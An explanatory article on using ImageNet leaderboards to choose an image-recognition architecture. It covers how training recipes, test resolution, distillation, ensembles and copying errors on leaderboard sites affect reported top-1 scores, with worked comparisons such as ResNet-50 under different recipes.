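# Choosing an image-recognition architecture from benchmark leaderboards

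## Image classifiers, ImageNet and leaderboards

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby" or "fire engine". Researchers compare classifiers on leaderboards, which are public tables that rank them by accuracy on a shared set of test images, usually ImageNet. Engineers who need a classifier often use a leaderboard to pick an architecture, which is the design of a network's layers and the connections between them. This is a reasonable place to start, but leaderboards rank trained models, not architectures. Each score also depends on how a team trained the network, on what data, with how much computing, and partly on chance, so the top-ranked model's architecture is worth considering but may not be the best choice.

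### How the networks work

The classifiers in these tables are neural networks. The input image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, so a 224-by-224-pixel image is 150,528 numbers. A series of layers turns these into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the prediction. The network's weights, which are millions of adjustable numbers, determine what the layers do. Training starts with random weights and repeats the same steps for each batch of labelled images. The network scores the images, a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels, and an optimizer shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

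A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, over the image. Filters are often 3 by 3. At each position the network multiplies the filter by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, which gives a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers apply their filters to the maps from earlier ones, so they respond to larger things like textures, wheels or ears. Using the same small filters across the whole image assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. ResNet, from 2015, is the classic example. It added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, which made very deep networks trainable (the 50 in "ResNet-50" is the number of layers). EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are later convolutional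 designs.

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. In a step called attention, the network computes how much each patch matters to every other patch, then updates each patch with a weighted mixture of the others. A patch in one corner can therefore use information from the opposite corner in the first layer, while in a convolutional network that information has to pass through many layers. Because attention works on pairs of patches, doubling the side of the image gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many pairs. A vision transformer also has fewer built-in assumptions about images and has to learn more from its training data, so its results tend to depend heavily on how much data and augmentation it gets. Many current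 designs mix convolution and attention.

### ImageNet-1k and the training recipe

ImageNet-1k has been the standard benchmark for image classification since 2012. It has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. The organisers of the original competition kept the test set labels private, so researchers report accuracy on the validation images, although many also use those images to choose between versions of a model.

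The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images whose highest-scoring predicted class matches the label. One percentage point is 500 images. In OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a long table of published results, the model CoCa is listed at 91.0% and BASIC-L at 90.98%. The difference is ten images, and because CoCa's figure has only one decimal place, BASIC-L could be the more accurate model.

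The training recipe is everything a team chooses about training except the architecture. It includes the number of epochs (passes through the training set), the optimizer, the loss, the image resolution and the regularization (measures that keep a network from memorising its training images). It also includes data augmentation, which is randomly cropping, recolouring or mixing images to give the network more variety. Recipes have changed a lot. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) lists the original ResNet recipe as 90 epochs in batches of 256 images, with weight updates scaled down tenfold every 30 epochs. The longest recipe it proposes for the same network runs for 600 epochs and blends training images together.

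Many teams also train the network first on a different, usually larger dataset (pretraining) and then on ImageNet-1k (fine-tuning). In the software library timm (PyTorch Image Models), each model's name includes much of this history. For example, Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2025) for the library lists `resnet50d.ra4_e3600_r224_in1k`. The part before the dot is the architecture, a ResNet-50 variant. The part after it gives the training recipe (ra4), the number of epochs (3,600), the training image size (224 pixels) and the training dataset (ImageNet-1k). A name ending in `in12k_ft_in1k` means the network was pretrained on ImageNet-12k, a larger set with more classes, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

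### What goes into a score

Wightman and colleagues put the dependence into a formula:

accuracy = f(A, T, N)

A is the architecture. T is the training setting and its hyperparameters, which are values a team picks by hand, such as the size of each weight update. N is measurement noise, which has two parts. The first is random variation: two training runs with identical settings give slightly different networks because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. The second is an upward bias that arises when a team tries many settings and uses the same images to choose the best one and report its accuracy. The formula has no term for extra data because the paper is about training on ImageNet-1k alone. On a leaderboard that mixes models with and without pretraining, it is simplest to count the pretraining under T.

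The gap between two leaderboard rows is f(A₁, T₁, N₁) − f(A₂, T₂, N₂). All three inputs can differ, so the reader cannot tell from the gap alone what caused it. The second architecture might have won with the first one's recipe, one team might have spent longer tuning, or the order might change in a second training run.

Six rows in the OpenCodePapers table use the same architecture, EfficientNet-L2, but their scores range from 88.37% to 90.2%. One paper changed the loss function, another the optimization method, another the image resolution, and others the way they used additional images. About forty rows lie between the best and worst of the six, so a reader who saw only the lowest would rank EfficientNet-L2 well behind architectures that it beats in the highest.

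Wightman and colleagues point out that the ideal comparison would use the best possible training recipe for each architecture. Finding those recipes is impractical. Noise aside, a leaderboard score is therefore a lower bound on what its architecture can achieve. A high score is a good reason to shortlist an architecture, but a modest score may only mean that people have spent less effort tuning its recipe. Older designs are most affected, because papers that introduce a new architecture mostly compare it with scores from earlier publications, whose recipes may have been weaker. Published scores for the unmodified ResNet-50 ranged from 75.2% to 79.5% before Wightman and colleagues reached 80.4% with it. Training every architecture with the same recipe helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, since the recipe may suit one design better than another.

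Accuracy also doesn't measure the computing resources a model needs. CoCa has 2.1 billion weights and ResNet-50 has 25.6 million, about one eightieth as many. A table sorted by accuracy puts CoCa first whether the classifier will run in a data centre or on a small device such as a doorbell.

### Where the rankings come from

For seven years, Papers with Code was the obvious place to look for leaderboards. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched the site in July 2018, and Facebook AI, now part of Meta, bought it in December 2019. Each leaderboard covered one combination of task, dataset and metric, such as image classification on ImageNet by top-1 accuracy, and linked every score to a paper and, where possible, to code. Researchers could add their own results. According to Coursera's guide to the site and its successors, it had about 1,500 leaderboards at the time of the purchase; CodeSOTA's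 *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) puts the number at the site's peak at 9,327. In a review of leading ImageNet methods, Byerly and colleagues called Papers with Code the best-known record of the state of the art. They also noticed that the top 40 ImageNet entries came from only 22 papers, so several high-ranking entries in a row may be different sizes of one team's model.

Meta shut down the site without warning in July 2025, and its address began redirecting to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Copies of the old tables survive on GitHub and Hugging Face, but they are no longer updated, so they don't include models from 2026.

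In May 2026 Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, relaunched Papers with Code at a new address. According to his post on the forum Hacker News (Rogge, 2026), AI agents read the papers and generate the leaderboards, and he checks the results. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Rogge, 2026) reported that the site held about 3,000 results a week after the launch. It also announced tables with more than one metric, such as the object-detection board, which now lists speed next to accuracy. In *Automatically Extracting Scientific Metrics with LLMs*, Duan and Guerzhoy tested methods for extracting scores automatically on 200 ImageNet papers they had annotated by hand. Errors arose where a paper was vague about which dataset it meant, gave its score only in a table, or left out top-1 accuracy.

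CodeSOTA, another successor, is run from Warsaw by one editor, Kacper Wikiel. Its stated rule for submissions is: "If it does not run, the row does not publish." The ImageNet table does not meet that standard. CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1K* has 22 rows, with CoCa on top at 91%. Sixteen are labelled "vendor" and six "verified". According to CodeSOTA's *Can You Trust This Data?*, a vendor score comes from the vendor's own documentation and should be treated with scepticism, while "verified" can mean that the score matches an official leaderboard or a peer-reviewed paper. Only "self-tested" means that CodeSOTA ran the model, and no ImageNet row has that label. Copying scores also lets mistakes through, such as a ResNet-50 row that pairs the name of one recipe with the score of another. CodeSOTA considers the benchmark saturated because its *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* reports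 no meaningful movement at the top for over two years. If that is right, the frozen tables are less out of date at the top than their age suggests, but 22 rows are weak evidence for it.

All of these boards mainly copy scores reported by others, which lets them include models whose weights are private. However, each team tested its own model in its own way. Wizwand, another successor that Coursera describes, tries to address this by using a language model to assess whether two reported results are comparable.

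Alternatively, one group can download the trained models and run them all itself. The best-known example is the set of result files that comes with timm, a library maintained by Ross Wightman, the first author of *ResNet strikes back*. According to Hugging Face's *Results*, the files cover every model in the library that has pretrained weights. OpenI's *Validation and Benchmark Results*, a copy of the notes to the files, adds that the accuracy tests cover models with an output layer for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The tests include the ordinary validation images, the same images with corrected labels, a newer collection of photographs made in the same way, and a set of sketches. Separate files record speed. A smaller board, *ImageNet-1k Leaderboard* (2025), tests all its models on one type of Nvidia chip and was last updated in September 2025.

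Re-running removes copying errors and makes the test conditions visible. The ResNet-50 variant named above scores 80.95% on 224-pixel test images and 81.84% on 288-pixel ones, with the same weights. The timm changelog lists both figures, while a copied table might have only the one that a paper's authors preferred. Re-running cannot equalise the training, however. As Hugging Face's *Model Summaries* explains, some of timm's weights come from the original authors, some are conversions from other software, and the rest are from Wightman's own training runs. In terms of the formula, the group has standardised how it measures f, but T still varies from row to row.

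For a reader choosing among models with public weights at the end of 2026, the timm files are the better starting point of the two kinds, but their accuracy results may be incomplete. The release notes in PyPI's *PyTorch Image Models* (2026) run to 3 November 2026 and include new speed measurements from January 2026, but the last accuracy-file update listed there is dated 31 October 2025. The library has gained many models since then, and some may not have a row yet.

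## Reading a leaderboard row

A leaderboard row usually has a model name, a score and a link to a paper. The paper often gives several scores for the same model, so the first step is to open it and find the exact number from the row. The surrounding table and its caption usually answer most of these questions:

- What data did the team use for pretraining, if any?
- What was the image resolution in training, and what was it in testing?
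- Did the network learn from another network (distillation), and if so, from which one?
- How many crops of each test image did the network classify?
- Does the score belong to one network, to an average of several networks' weights, or to an ensemble?
- Who trained the network, and who measured the score?

If the number isn't in the paper, the row probably contains a copying error or another team's result.

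DeiT-B is a good row to practise on. CodeSOTA lists it at 83.1%, with a note that it was trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k without distillation. The model has the same design as ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 86 million weights, and differs only in its training. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) reports 81.8% with 224-pixel images and 83.1% for a version fine-tuned and tested at 384 pixels. CodeSOTA's note is accurate but omits the resolution, which accounts for the 1.3-point difference. The larger images also cut the speed on one Nvidia V100 chip from 292 images per second to 86.

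The paper has other scores for nearly the same network, and leaderboards have picked different ones:

| Test image | Distilled | Epochs | Top-1 | Leaderboard row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | no | 300 | 81.8% | |
| 384 pixels | no | 300 | 83.1% | "DeiT-B" on CodeSOTA |
| 224 pixels | yes | 300 | 83.4% | |
| 224 pixels | yes | 1,000 | 84.2% | "DeiT-B" on OpenCodePapers |
| 384 pixels | yes | 300 | 84.5% | |
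| 384 pixels | yes | 1,000 | 85.2% | "DeiT-B Distilled" on CodeSOTA |

The OpenCodePapers row combines the name and size of the plain network with a score from the distilled one. On CodeSOTA, the two DeiT-B rows are 2.1 points apart. Distillation adds 1.4 of those points at 384 pixels and longer training adds the other 0.7, although the row names suggest that distillation explains the whole gap.

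### Test resolution

A network can do better on test images larger than its training images, even without fine-tuning. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) traced this to how software prepares the images. In training, the software picks a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of each image's area and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, which usually magnifies the objects inside it. In testing, the software shrinks the whole image until its shorter side is about 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 by 224, so objects usually look smaller than they did in training.

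For a square image, the mismatch in an object's apparent size is

size in testing / size in training = σ × 256 / 224

where σ is the side of the random rectangle as a fraction of the image's side, between 0.28 and 1. The average works out at about 0.8, so a typical object looks a fifth smaller in the test than it did in training. This matters because a convolutional network has no built-in way to recognise a pattern at a new size and has to learn each size from examples. Enlarging the test image by 1/0.8, or 1.25 times, removes the average mismatch, which for a network trained at 224 pixels means testing at about 280.

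The measurements fit this well. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0% at that size, 78.0% at 256 and 78.4% at 288. Accuracy then fell to 77.7% at 384 and 76.6% at 448, because a second effect works in the opposite direction. Just before its final layer, ResNet-50 averages each feature map over all its positions. Each map has 49 positions for a 224-pixel image and 196 for a 448-pixel one, and averages over more positions vary less. The final layer therefore receives values outside the range it learned to handle.

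Fine-tuning a small part of the network at the end, at the test resolution, corrects this. The best test size then moved to 384 pixels and the score rose to 79.0%, a total gain of 2 points.

Vision transformers also become more accurate with larger images, but they normally need fine-tuning first. A 384-pixel image has 576 patches instead of 196, and the network has learned position codes for only 196. Software can interpolate the missing codes before the team fine-tunes the network. The improvement shrinks at larger sizes. DeiT-B, fine-tuned at different sizes, scored 79.9% at 160 pixels, 82.7% at 320 and 83.1% at 384. OpenCodePapers lists MaxViT-B, which mixes convolution and attention, at 84.94% for 224 pixels, 86.34% for 384 and 86.7% for 512.

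Leaderboards often omit the input resolution when they copy a score. CodeSOTA lists Apple's AIMv2-3B at 89.5% without a resolution. OpenCodePapers has two rows for the model, one at 88.5% and one at 89.5%, and the higher one has "448 res" in its name.

### Crops, averaged weights and ensembles

Many older papers report ten-crop results. The network classifies the centre of the image, the four corners and the mirror image of each, and the team averages the ten sets of scores. An object that is cut off in one crop may be complete in another, so the average is usually a little more accurate. Using ten crops takes ten times as much computing per image. In the 2019 resolution study, it raised the accuracy of PNASNet-5, a large network, from 83.7% to 83.9%. Averaging over image sizes works similarly. Touvron and colleagues raised the fine-tuned ResNet-50 from 79.0% to 79.5% by combining its predictions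 at 352 and 384 pixels.

Evaluators also choose what fraction of the image a single central crop covers, usually 0.875 (224 divided by 256). Wightman and colleagues used 0.95 for their ResNet-50. Over ten training runs with their longest recipe, this change raised average accuracy only from 80.18% to 80.24%, so the choice matters little for this network.

An ensemble runs several different networks on each image and combines their predictions. This helps because networks with similar accuracy make different mistakes. In the DeiT study, a convolutional network was wrong on 17.1% of the images and DeiT-B on 18.2%, yet their answers differed on 13.3%. When one network gives a wrong answer with low confidence, a correct answer with higher confidence from another network can override it. The drawback is that every network has to run on every image.

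Weight averaging avoids that slowdown. A team fine-tunes one pretrained network several times with different settings, then averages the weights of the resulting networks. The result, called a model soup, is a single network that runs as fast as the original. OpenCodePapers lists a soup of ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer, at 90.94%, and CodeSOTA lists ViT-G/14 without that label at 90.45%. Averaging may not explain the whole difference, since the fine-tuning could also differ. A milder form keeps a running average of the weights during a single training run. It improved DeiT-B by about 0.1 points, but the gain disappeared after fine-tuning.

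### Distillation

In distillation, a network (the student) learns from the outputs of another network (the teacher) as well as from the labels. The version that worked best for DeiT uses the teacher's top prediction as a second label. The loss is

½ × (error against the true label) + ½ × (error against the teacher's prediction)

The teacher helps partly because random cropping can make an image's label wrong. If the label is "cat" and the crop contains only the lawn behind the cat, the teacher's prediction may describe the crop better. DeiT has one output for the label and another for the teacher's prediction. Combining them at test time gave 83.4%, compared with 83.0% and 83.1% for the individual outputs.

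A student model can score higher than its teacher. DeiT's usual teacher was RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network that scored 82.9%. A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a better student. A plain DeiT-B with 81.8% produced a student with 81.9%, while a smaller RegNetY with only 80.0% produced one with 82.7%. Touvron and colleagues think the student picks up some of the convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images.

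DeiT's teacher was trained on ImageNet-1k alone, so the student got no extra data even indirectly. Some teachers are trained on more data. OpenCodePapers lists a ViT-B/16 at 88.6%, 6.8 points above the plain DeiT-B, which has the same architecture. The linked paper is about scaling vision transformers to 22 billion weights, but this network has 86 million. A larger network from the same paper, ViT-L/16, is labelled "384res, distilled from ViT-22B". The ViT-B/16 is almost certainly another student of ViT-22B, but its row doesn't list a teacher. The 88.6% is useful to an engineer who can download those weights, but it is a poor guide to how well the architecture will perform for a team that trains it without such a teacher.

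### Four neighbouring rows on CodeSOTA

CodeSOTA lists ResNet-50 twice, at 80.4% and 76.15%. The deeper ResNet-152 and the small EfficientNet-B0 come between the two, so the table appears to rank ResNet-50 both above and below each of them. The sources explain why:

| Row | Listed score | How the team got it | Score with one shared recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 "A3" | 80.4% | 2021 recipe, one crop | 80.4% |
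| ResNet-152 | 78.6% | original network, ten crops | 82.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.1% | original recipe | 77.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | older torchvision weights, one crop | 80.4% |

The last column comes from Wightman and colleagues, who trained all three architectures with A1, the longest of their three recipes. With that recipe, ResNet-152 scores higher than ResNet-50, as its extra depth would suggest, and EfficientNet-B0 comes last. ResNet-152 ranks below the upper ResNet-50 row on CodeSOTA, even with ten crops, because its recipe is older. The 76.15% score is also out of date, since it comes from the baseline weights in torchvision, PyTorch's image library. The library's maintainers later raised the same architecture to 80.9%, according to PyTorch's *how to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives*.

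The top row also contains the copying error mentioned earlier. CodeSOTA labels it A3, but in the source paper A3 scores 78.1% and A1 scores 80.4%. If the label is right, the row belongs one place lower, below ResNet-152. If the score is right, anyone who plans a training run from the label will underestimate the time it takes, because A3 takes 15 hours on four V100 chips and A1 takes 110 hours.

CodeSOTA's row for EfficientNetV2-L has a similar problem. It lists a score of 85.7% with the note "Pretrained on ImageNet-21K", a larger dataset. OpenCodePapers lists 85.7% without that pretraining and 86.8% with it, so either the note or the score in CodeSOTA's row appears to be wrong.

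Dates can mislead too. CodeSOTA lists December 2025 as the submission date for CoCa, the leading model, although the paper came out in May 2022. According to the small print, a date can be the day CodeSOTA accessed the source. A reader who misses that note could mistake a 2022 model for a recent advance.

### One architecture, five scores

OpenCodePapers, which preserves the old Papers with Code table, has several scores for EfficientNet-L2, as noted earlier. Five of the rows show which training methods produced them. The network has 480 million weights in each case:

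| Method | Top-1 | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 88.4% | a teacher network labels extra images for the student to learn from |
| FixEfficientNet | 88.5% | corrects the mismatch between training and test resolution |
| SAM | 88.61% | the optimizer looks for weights that still work well after small changes |
| ALIGN | 88.64% | pretraining on web images and their captions |
| Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | the teacher adjusts its labels according to the student's progress |

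A gap of 1.8 points between two different architectures is therefore weak evidence about the designs if the training methods differ too.

The table also shows that the benefit of a method depends on the network. FixEfficientNet scores only 0.1 points higher than Noisy Student with EfficientNet-L2, but 0.9 points higher with the much smaller EfficientNet-B3 (85% versus 84.1%).

Some entries are listed under the wrong paper. One row, "Adlik-ViT-SG+Swin_large+Convnext_xlarge(384)", scores 88.36% and links to *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, the paper that introduced ConvNeXt. The plus signs in its name indicate an ensemble of three networks, two of them vision transformers. The ensemble has 1.8 billion weights, while the best single ConvNeXt in the table has 350 million and scores 87.8%. Anyone who sorted the table by paper and took the highest score would credit ConvNeXt alone with a result that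 also depends on the two transformers.

The size and computation columns can reveal other mistakes. The table lists ResNet-RS-50, a ResNet-50 variant, with a score of 84.4% and 192 million weights, about seven times as many as an ordinary ResNet-50. But it also lists 4.6 billion operations per image, which would fit a small network. The most likely explanation is that someone combined the name and operation count of the smallest model in the paper with the score and size of the largest. Two rows for BEiT-L also disagree about its size, with one listing 331 million weights and the other 86 million.

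### The highest score

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) pretrained CoCa, which leads both tables, on captioned web images and on JFT-3B, a dataset of labelled images. Its 91.0% is for the fully fine-tuned network. With the image encoder frozen and only a small classification part trained on top, it scored 90.6%. About half of CoCa's weights are in the image encoder, and the rest process text.

At least two papers report more. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a new optimizer, Lion, found by computer search. Training the BASIC-L network with Lion instead of its previous optimizer raised its score from 90.9% to 91.1%, which moved it from just below CoCa to just above it without any change to its design.

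*OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023) reports what appears to be the highest score so far, 92.4%, for a network trained on images, video, audio, text and 3D data. The score warrants some caution. In the same paper, an enlarged vision transformer with a similar number of weights reached 89.1% when trained on images alone, so the other kinds of data would have to account for most of the 3.3-point gain. The paper also reports its own result on Places-365, a set of scene photographs, as 63.5% in a table and 61.6% in the text. OpenCodePapers lists the successor, OmniVec2, at only 89.3%.

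The record has therefore risen by 1.4 points since May 2022 if OmniVec counts, and by 0.1 points, or 50 images, if it doesn't.

An apparent record of 97.1% on Wizwand is probably a result listed on the wrong board. Under *image classification*, the site splits ImageNet into several boards with slightly different names. CoCa leads "ImageNet 1k (val)" with 91%, RevCol-H leads "ImageNet-1K 1.0 (val)" with 90%, and a method called AutoV leads "ImageNet-1K" with 97.1%. AutoV's lead of more than six points over CoCa suggests that its figure comes from a different task or a different set of images.

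### Signs that two rows cannot be compared

Any of these is a reason to go back to the papers before drawing a conclusion about the architectures:

- Only one of the names includes an image size, such as 384 or 512.
- One row mentions 21k, 22k, JFT or another pretraining dataset and the other doesn't.
- One network had a teacher, or scores several points more than other rows with the same architecture and size.
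- A name contains a plus sign or the word "soup", or the number of weights doesn't suit the architecture.
- One score is an average over several crops or image sizes.
- The papers are years apart, and nobody has retrained the older network.
- Different teams measured the two scores, and at least one of them didn't publish its test settings.
- The linked paper doesn't contain the score, or gives it for a different version of the model.

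## Separating the architecture from the training recipe

The original ResNet-50 and the version that Wightman and colleagues trained in 2021 have the same layers, but their scores differ by five points. Many leaderboard gaps between different architectures are smaller than that. To judge how much of a gap comes from the architecture, it helps to know what a modern training recipe contains, how much it raises a network's score, and whether the gain is the same for every architecture.

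### What a modern recipe contains

Modern recipes run for longer, and they change the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) more gradually. Older recipes cut it tenfold at fixed epochs. Most newer ones follow a cosine curve:

learning rate at update t = ½ × (1 + cos(πt / T)) × starting rate

T is the total number of updates. The rate falls slowly at first, reaches half its starting value midway and levels off near zero, so the network makes large changes for much of the run and fine adjustments at the end. In *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), He, Zhang and colleagues raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 variant from 77.16% to 77.91% by changing only the schedule.

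During long training, a network that sees the same photograph 600 times can start to memorise it. Most of the other ingredients in the training recipe make memorising harder by changing the images, the labels or the network during training.

RandAugment alters each image by applying a few operations picked at random from a list that includes rotating, shearing and changing the contrast. The team only has to set the number of operations and their strength.

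Mixup blends two training images and their labels:

new image = λ × image₁ + (1 − λ) × image₂

new label = λ × label₁ + (1 − λ) × label₂

For each blend, the software randomly draws λ, a number between 0 and 1, from a Beta(α, α) distribution. If λ is 0.7, it overlays a cat image and a dog image and labels the result "70% cat, 30% dog". The team chooses α. With a small value such as 0.2, λ is usually close to 0 or 1, so most blends look like one image with a faint trace of another.

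CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label by area. If a rectangle from a dog picture covers 30% of a cat picture, the label is 70% cat and 30% dog. The pixels stay sharp, and the network has to recognise the cat from whatever part remains visible.

Label smoothing changes only the labels. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the score for the correct class moves further above the others, so training never stops pushing them apart. Label smoothing sets the target probability to 1 − ε for the correct class and shares ε equally among the rest. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the targets are 0.9 and about 0.0001. The best gap between the correct score and the others is then finite:

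ln(999 × 0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 9.1

He and colleagues measured the gaps in a network trained this way, and they did cluster around 9.1 on the validation images.

Stochastic depth switches off randomly chosen blocks of layers during training, and the shortcuts in a ResNet carry the data past them. This keeps the network from depending too heavily on any one block. At test time all blocks are active, and the full network behaves a little like an average of many shallower ones.

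*Stimulative Training++* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2023) collects published scores for ResNet-50 with one ingredient added to the training recipe. The scores are 78.6% with CutMix, 77.9% with Mixup, 77.6% with RandAugment, 77.5% with stochastic depth and 76.4% with label smoothing. They are a rough guide to each ingredient's effect, because the scores without the ingredient ranged from 75.8% to 77.2% across papers.

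The gains also overlap. CutMix and RandAugment share a baseline of 76.3%, so adding their separate gains of 2.3 and 1.3 points would give 79.9%. Wightman and colleagues' best recipe uses both, along with Mixup, label smoothing, stochastic depth and a much longer schedule, yet its accuracy is only half a point higher than that sum.

### ResNet-50 from 75.3% to 80.4%

The scores below are all for the unmodified ResNet-50, tested on 224-pixel images. They come from Wightman and colleagues, whose own recipes are A1, A2 and A3.

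| Recipe | Epochs | Notable features | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2015) | 90 | simple augmentation | 75.3% |
| PyTorch baseline | 90 | random crops of varying size and shape | 76.1% |
| Resolution study (2019) | 120 | larger batches | 77.0% |
| DeiT (2020) | 300 | all the ingredients above | 78.4% |
| Model-scaling study (2021) | 400 | automatically chosen augmentation, Mixup, label smoothing | 79.5% |
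| A3 | 100 | 160-pixel training images | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | stochastic depth, no label smoothing | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | stochastic depth and label smoothing | 80.4% |

More ingredients don't always give a higher score. DeiT's recipe has more of them than the model-scaling recipe but scores 1.1 points less on ResNet-50. The model-scaling recipe trains for 100 more epochs, which may explain some of the gap. However, A2 trains for the same 300 epochs as DeiT's recipe and scores 1.4 points more. DeiT's recipe was designed for a vision transformer, while A2 was tuned for ResNet-50.

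The A1, A2 and A3 recipes all use RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, with a cosine schedule and batches of 2,048 images. They also use an unusual loss. When a training image blends a cat and a dog, the standard loss uses target probabilities that add up to 1. Wightman and colleagues instead treat each of the 1,000 classes as a separate yes-or-no question and mark both animals "yes". A2 scored 79.85% with this loss, compared with 79.31% for the best A2 result they report with the standard loss.

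A1 trains for 600 epochs and the original recipe for 90, but A1 makes fewer weight updates because its batches are larger. It makes about 375,000 updates, while the original recipe made 450,000 with batches of 256. A1 still uses much more computation in total, since each update processes eight times as many images.

Wightman and colleagues then changed individual ingredients to see which ones mattered. For stochastic depth and label smoothing, the answer depended on the length of training:

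| Setting | A1 (600 epochs) | A2 (300 epochs) | A3 (100 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic depth off | 79.94% | 79.79% | 78.06% |
| Stochastic depth at 0.05 | 80.38% | 79.85% | 77.57% |
| Stochastic depth at 0.1 | 80.12% | 79.62% | 77.32% |
| Label smoothing off | 80.22% | 79.85% | 78.06% |
| Label smoothing on | 80.38% | 79.58% | 77.99% |

Stochastic depth at 0.05 raises the score by 0.4 points with the longest recipe but lowers it by 0.5 with the shortest. It slows learning early on, and a short run ends before the benefit appears. The smallest differences in the table mean little, since changing the random seed alone typically moves the score by about 0.1 points.

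The learning rate mattered more than either ingredient. With everything else in A2 fixed, a starting rate of 0.002 gave 78.24%, 0.003 gave 79.16%, 0.005 gave 79.85% and 0.008 gave 79.63%. A team that tried only the lowest rate would have reported 1.6 points less for the same architecture and ingredients. So a comparison may be unfair even if the paper reports using "Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment" for every network.

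Quite different training recipes can produce the same score. Mehta, Abdolhosseini and Rastegari (2022), in *CVNets*, a paper about Apple's training library, compare three 600-epoch recipes for ResNet-50: A1, one from torchvision and one from CVNets. The recipes differ in optimizer, loss, batch size and training resolution, but the paper lists all three at 80.4%. A year later, Ye and colleagues reached 81.0% in 400 epochs, so 80.4% was not the architecture's limit. In each update, their method also trains a randomly chosen shallower part of the network to match the output of the whole. It needs no extra data or separate teacher, and the final network is still an ordinary ResNet-50.

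### A training paper that also changed the network

*Bag of Tricks* is a well-known example of how much recipes matter. Its headline result is an increase from 75.3% to 79.29% for ResNet-50, but about a quarter of the gain comes from changes to the architecture:

| Step | Top-1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the original ResNet paper | 75.3% | |
| The team's own baseline | 75.87% | 0.6 |
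| Larger batches, 16-bit arithmetic and related adjustments | 76.21% | 0.3 |
| Three small design changes | 77.16% | 0.95 |
| Cosine schedule, label smoothing, Mixup and distillation | 79.29% | 2.1 |

Two of the design changes fix the same flaw. At several points ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its feature maps by applying a 1-by-1 filter at every second position in each direction, which ignores three quarters of the values. The modified network moves the halving to a 3-by-3 filter in the main path, and in the shortcut it averages neighbouring values before applying the filter. The third change replaces the large 7-by-7 filter at the start with three layers of 3-by-3 filters. The resulting network, ResNet-50-D, has about the same number of weights as ResNet-50 but, by the paper's count, needs 4.3 billion operations per image instead of 3.8 billion.

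The 79.29% is therefore a result for ResNet-50-D, but Ye and colleagues' comparison lists it as "ResNet50 + bag of tricks", among results for the unmodified network. The only sign of the modification is in the operations column, which gives 4.3 billion for this row and 4.1 billion for the others.

### What a common recipe does to reported gaps

Wightman and colleagues also trained more than twenty other architectures with A1, A2 and A3, without adjusting the settings. The next table shows how far some of them scored above ResNet-50 (or below it, with a minus sign), first on previously published scores and then under two of the shared recipes. ResNet-50 scored 76.1%, 80.4% and 78.1% in the three columns.

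| Architecture | Operations per image | Published scores | A1 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 4.6 billion | 3.7 | 0.2 | −4.3 |
| RegNetY-4GF | 4.0 billion | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50-D | 4.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 11.6 billion | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.4 billion | 1.0 | −3.4 | −5.1 |

ViT-S is a small vision transformer, similar in size to ResNet-50. Its published 79.8% came from DeiT's 300-epoch recipe, while ResNet-50's 76.1% came from 90 epochs of simpler training. When both are trained with A1, ViT-S is only slightly ahead. With A3 it falls far behind, as expected, because a vision transformer has more to learn from its training data. A3's smaller training images may also hurt it, since a 160-pixel image has only 100 patches instead of 196. An engineer limited to a short training run from scratch would do much better with ResNet-50, even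 though ViT-S has the higher published score.

RegNetY-4GF, a convolutional network from a systematic study of network designs, has a published lead of 3.3 points over ResNet-50. Two thirds of that lead disappears under A1, but RegNetY-4GF stays about a point ahead with either recipe. It also has fewer weights than ResNet-50 and needs slightly fewer operations. Together, these results are much better evidence of a superior design than the published lead.

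With A1, ResNet-50 gains more than four points, while EfficientNet-B0's score barely changes because its original recipe was already elaborate. EfficientNet-B0 therefore goes from 1.0 points ahead of ResNet-50 to 3.4 points behind. It still needs only a tenth as many operations, so it may be the better choice for a phone.

ResNet-152's lead changes least because both networks are ResNets and their published scores came from similar training recipes. Leaderboard gaps between sizes of one architecture, trained by one team, are generally easier to trust than gaps between different architecture families.

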